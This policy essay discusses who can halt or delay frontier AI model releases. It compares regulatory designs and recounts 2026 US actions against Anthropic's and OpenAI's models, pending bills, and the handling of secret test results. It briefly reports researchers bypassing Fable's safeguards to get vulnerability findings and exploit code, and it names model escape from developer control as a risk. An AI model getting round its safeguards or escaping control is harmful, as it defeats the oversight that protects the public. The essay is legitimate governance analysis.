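OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees made its critics more suspicious. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the two groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He said embedded auditing would work only if auditors had the same access as employees "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". He accused OpenAI of quietly abandoning Altman's promise. Korbak may have a grievance over his dismissal, but his account of the limits is similar to Von Arx's.

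The assessors can publish their findings after OpenAI has removed confidential information, according to Boise State Public Radio. OpenAI therefore has a say in what the public can read, and it controls much of what the assessors can see. A law could let the company withhold confidential information from the public version but require the assessors to send the full report to a regulator, who could check whether the missing passages were really confidential.

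## Who can stop a model, and who can overrule the body

An assessor's report protects people only if someone can act on it. In a hypothetical case, three weeks before a developer plans to release a model, outside testers report that it solved 55 of 100 cyberattack tasks, above the limit of 50. The developer objects that the testers gave the model hacking tools that no customer will have. It adds that with only 100 tasks, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 65%, so the model may be within the limit, but the testers stand by their result.

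### One failed test under four designs

| Design | Who decides | What happens to the release during the dispute | Who hears the appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing regulator | The regulator | It waits | A panel inside the agency, the agency's heads, then a federal court |
| SRO | Its staff for extra tests, the supervising agency for a ban | It waits for the extra tests | The board, the supervising agency, then a federal court |
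| EU law today | The European Commission | It can go ahead | The EU's General Court, then the Court of Justice |
| IAEA-style agency | The developer's own government | It goes ahead unless that government steps in | National courts, if the government acts |

A licensing regulator could stop this model by being slow, because the developer can't release it without permission. Congress could set a deadline, but it would also have to say what happens when the deadline passes. If silence counted as approval, an understaffed regulator would let dangerous models through. If silence counted as refusal, the regulator could still block a model by not answering.

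The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used this kind of power for decades. It can modify, suspend or revoke a reactor's licence, and can make the order take effect immediately if public safety requires it. The operator can then ask for a hearing, usually before a lawyer and two technical experts who work for the agency. Until they decide the case, the operator can ask them to lift the order if it rests on "mere suspicion" rather than adequate evidence. Further appeals go to the commissioners, whom the president can probably now dismiss at will, and then to a federal appeals court. In March 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The plant stayed closed for about two years.

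The use of two technical experts is the feature most worth copying for AI. In the invented case, they could have a second team rerun the test with 400 tasks, perhaps within a week. If the model again solved 55%, the whole plausible range would be above the limit, and the developer's statistical objection would fail. More tasks wouldn't settle which tools the testers should have used, because that depends on which attackers the rule is meant to stop.

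Under Thomas's plan for an American SRO, staff could order extra tests of a borderline model like this one, and the developer could appeal to the board. Nearly half the board would come from the industry, mostly from the developer's competitors, who would gain from every week of delay and might learn about the unreleased model at the hearing. FINRA sends disciplinary appeals to a separate committee with a majority from outside the industry. An AI body could go further and exclude competitors from the case. If the supervising agency, rather than the SRO, banned the model, only a court could overrule it, so the developer would have fewer ways to appeal a ban than an order for more tests.

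European law doesn't require permission, so the developer could release the model on schedule. The Commission would then have to build a case. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, examine a general-purpose model directly, and request that the developer reduce a serious risk or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Act calls these "requests", but the Commission can fine a company that ignores one. Before making such a request, it can also talk to the developer and accept binding promises instead. The developer could challenge a decision in the General Court, where a full case often takes more than a year. The decision would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it at the developer's request.

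Since August, the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents, a much milder step than ordering a model off the market.

An agency modelled on the IAEA would report a failed test to its member states, which would ask the developer's government to deal with it. If that government refused, the states could complain to the Security Council, a step that took the IAEA's Board nearly fifteen months in Iran's case. The developer couldn't appeal against the finding, because only states belong to the agency, so it would have to persuade its own government to argue its case. A government that accepted the finding could stop the model the same day, but only if its own law gave it that power.

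### How Washington stopped models without a regulator

The United States had no standing body with these powers in June 2026, but within a month it took two models off the market and delayed a third.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order relied on export controls, which can treat giving a foreigner access to a technology inside the United States as an export, so it also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched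 off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

The letter didn't explain the security concern, and Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence. The concern came from a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that their method got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could do them too. Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an interest in playing down the problem, but the order gave no reasons that an outsider could compare with the company's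 account.

To get its models back, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases, although it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

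Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attached conditions to lifting the restrictions. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones. Lutnick could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce". No one had ruled on whether the restrictions were justified.

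OpenAI's case was less formal. Two White House offices asked the company to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI agreed on 26 June. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) describes how the company sent officials the names of proposed customers and received feedback. The company called the arrangement voluntary, but sources told Tom's Hardware that Lutnick had phoned Sam Altman to warn him against releasing the model publicly without approval.

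CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI kept engineers in Washington to answer questions. GPT-5.6 went on general release on 9 July. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) cites a source who said the government had approved the release. A White House official denied this, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and pointing out that Trump's June order rules out compulsory licensing. Altman said OpenAI had made changes during the talks, but according to Fortune (2026) he didn't say what they were. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the two-week delay made the model any safer.

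If the White House was right, OpenAI had no order to appeal, and it is very hard to sue over a phone call that officially changed nothing. Dean Ball, who used to advise the administration on AI, called the arrangement an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Anthropic was only slightly better off. It had a formal order to challenge, but Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary law on court review of agencies.

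### The bills that would set out the power

Anthropic said on the night of the order that government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law. Politico reported in October that the company was circulating a draft bill to create such a process. Under the draft, the government could stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

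Under Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine developers regularly. Developers could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found a danger covered by the bill would have 72 hours to tell the department, which would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other agency could suspend one. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, described the text on 5 November as an early, private draft.

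This power is much weaker than that of the aviation-style regulator Amodei proposed in June, which could itself have blocked a model. It might not even have prevented Commerce's June order, which barred foreigners from using Fable but didn't formally suspend it. Everyone else lost access too because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign. A court would have to decide whether an order like that counted as a suspension.

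The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use without first going to court. The secretary would have to find in writing that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), a provisional order could rest on a preliminary finding and would lapse after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after a fresh finding. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. The civil penalty for breaching an order would be up to $10 million per violation per day, according to PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation.

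Neither bill fits the invented case well. A score of 55 out of 100 suggests the model could help an attacker, but it doesn't show that a disaster is imminent. A judge would probably want to know who was planning the attack. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, supports the FRONTIER Act but wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is close. A power to delay a release for a few weeks after a failed test would need a lower standard of proof than a power to shut down a model that millions of people already use.

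A 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers to put their most powerful models through an Energy Department testing programme before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

None of these proposals was close to becoming law. The FRONTIER Act went to committee on 23 July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December on a combined package. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to start again. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill that might also involve the courts, but their talks had stalled by late September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and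 Gold, 2026). President Trump has suggested he wouldn't sign new rules because he thinks existing powers are adequate, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Reuters, 2026).

### Officials who misuse the power

An official who can stop a dangerous model can also stop a safe one because of who developed it. Suppose two developers' models both solve 55 of the 100 tasks. The official delays one and clears the other, whose developer donated to the president's campaign. Each decision might look reasonable alone, so the public would notice the unfairness only if it could compare the scores.

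If Anthropic's tests were accurate, the government withdrew Fable for something competitors' models could also do. That would be unequal treatment, whatever the motive. Anthropic had fallen out with the Pentagon a few months earlier after questioning how the military was using its AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026). This does not prove that the order was a punishment. Anthropic called it a misunderstanding, and within two weeks the government also put pressure on OpenAI, which was not part of that quarrel. But retaliation is hard to rule out when a government gives no reasons.

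It can also punish a critic without stopping anything. After Lutnick's letter, Anthropic knew that the controls could return if circumstances changed. An executive in that position might reasonably decide not to criticise the administration in the month before a launch.

Power over who uses a model may be more dangerous than power over whether it is released. In June the government had a say over which customers received GPT-5.6 first. A less scrupulous administration could keep the best hacking model for its own agencies and a few friendly companies, while telling journalists, opposition parties and foreign governments that it was too dangerous for them. Some European lawmakers already call Washington's control over access a "kill switch", according to Sobhan. A partial remedy would be to require every order to list who keeps access and why, and to apply the same safety conditions to government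 users.

A regulator can also favour a developer by failing to block its model. In the invented case, the head of the regulator might overrule the testers and allow the model's release. The developer would have no reason to appeal, and in most designs nobody else could. American nuclear law, by contrast, lets people ask for a hearing if a reactor licence may affect their interests. Almost anyone could claim that a frontier model affects them, so an open right of appeal would bring an AI regulator more cases than it could handle. Congress could instead give the right to a few parties, such as state attorneys general and the testers the regulator overruled.

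### What the checks cost in time

Requiring written reasons is the check that takes the least effort. An official who already has evidence can summarise it in an hour or two, and the developer can start answering that evening. If the June letter had identified Amazon's method, Anthropic could have begun comparing Fable with weaker models at once instead of guessing what had alarmed the government. Requiring a long, polished justification would be a mistake, because the danger would grow while lawyers drafted it.

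Time limits protect developers less than they seem to. The controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days, well within the 45 that the FRONTIER Act would allow for a provisional order. If a 90-day final order followed, a model could be off the market for 135 days without any renewal. Competitors might have released better models by then, so even an order that a court later threw out could cost the developer most of its sales. A limit does ensure that an order expires if officials lose interest in it.

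A judge can issue a temporary order within hours if the case is clear. But under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator could take three days to report a danger, and Commerce would then have to prepare its case before a judge could act. The attack on Hugging Face lasted six days, though it wouldn't have met the draft's threshold. Baker Botts notes that no disclosed incident has caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Judges may also struggle to evaluate a disputed hacking test, and American judges tend to defer to the government on national security.

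When a court should review a regulator's order depends on whether the model is already in use. If agents are attacking other people's computers, the regulator should be able to stop them first and defend its order before a judge a few days later. An unreleased model harms nobody, so a regulator could delay its release for a fixed period, say 30 days, and need a judge's approval for anything longer. Models that anyone can download need a decision before release, because no order can recall the copies.

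Congress is slower than a court, but it can look for patterns. A committee could demand every order from the past two years and ask why one company had received most of them. Democrats won both houses in November, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and the White House's ties to industry. Some are also lobbying against a special committee on AI because they want to protect their own committees' jurisdiction. An opposition party investigates more eagerly than the president's own party, so this check is weakest when one party controls both Congress and the White House.

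### Secret test results

All these checks depend on someone seeing the evidence, and some of it will be secret. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would allow some classified evaluations, and Trump's June order calls for a classified measure of hacking ability. A developer could fail a test without learning how the government had scored it.

In the United States, people normally need a security clearance and a work-related reason to see classified results. Members of Congress and federal judges don't need clearances, but their staff do, and leaders often restrict the most sensitive material to a few committees. A company can have some employees cleared, but foreign nationals generally can't get a clearance, so the engineer who understands a model best might not be allowed to read the case against it. On an SRO's board, members without clearances would have to vote on the advice of those who had them.

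The government can also show secret evidence to a judge without showing it to the company. The judge then hears only one side on the most important facts. In the invented case, the developer mainly argues that the testers used unrealistic tools, and it can't argue this properly if the list of tools is classified.

American courts have set a minimum for disclosure. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that the government should have shown Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, the unclassified evidence behind an order to sell its wind farm projects near a naval site in Oregon. The company had no right to the classified evidence. Britain goes further in some cases by appointing special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who see the secret evidence and argue for the excluded side. They generally can't discuss that evidence with the people they represent, which would be a serious handicap in a technical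 dispute. An AI court could give the advocate a cleared engineer from outside the company to rerun the test and look for mistakes.

Much of a test report doesn't need to be secret. A regulator could publish its decision, the score, the limit, the margin of error and the general type of attack, while withholding the tasks and the successful methods. An attacker would learn very little from knowing that a model solved 55 of 100 tasks. The regulator could release more once developers had fixed the weaknesses, and set the date in advance so that nobody could delay publication to avoid embarrassment. Journalists could then compare how it treated different companies, even if they had to wait a few months for the details.
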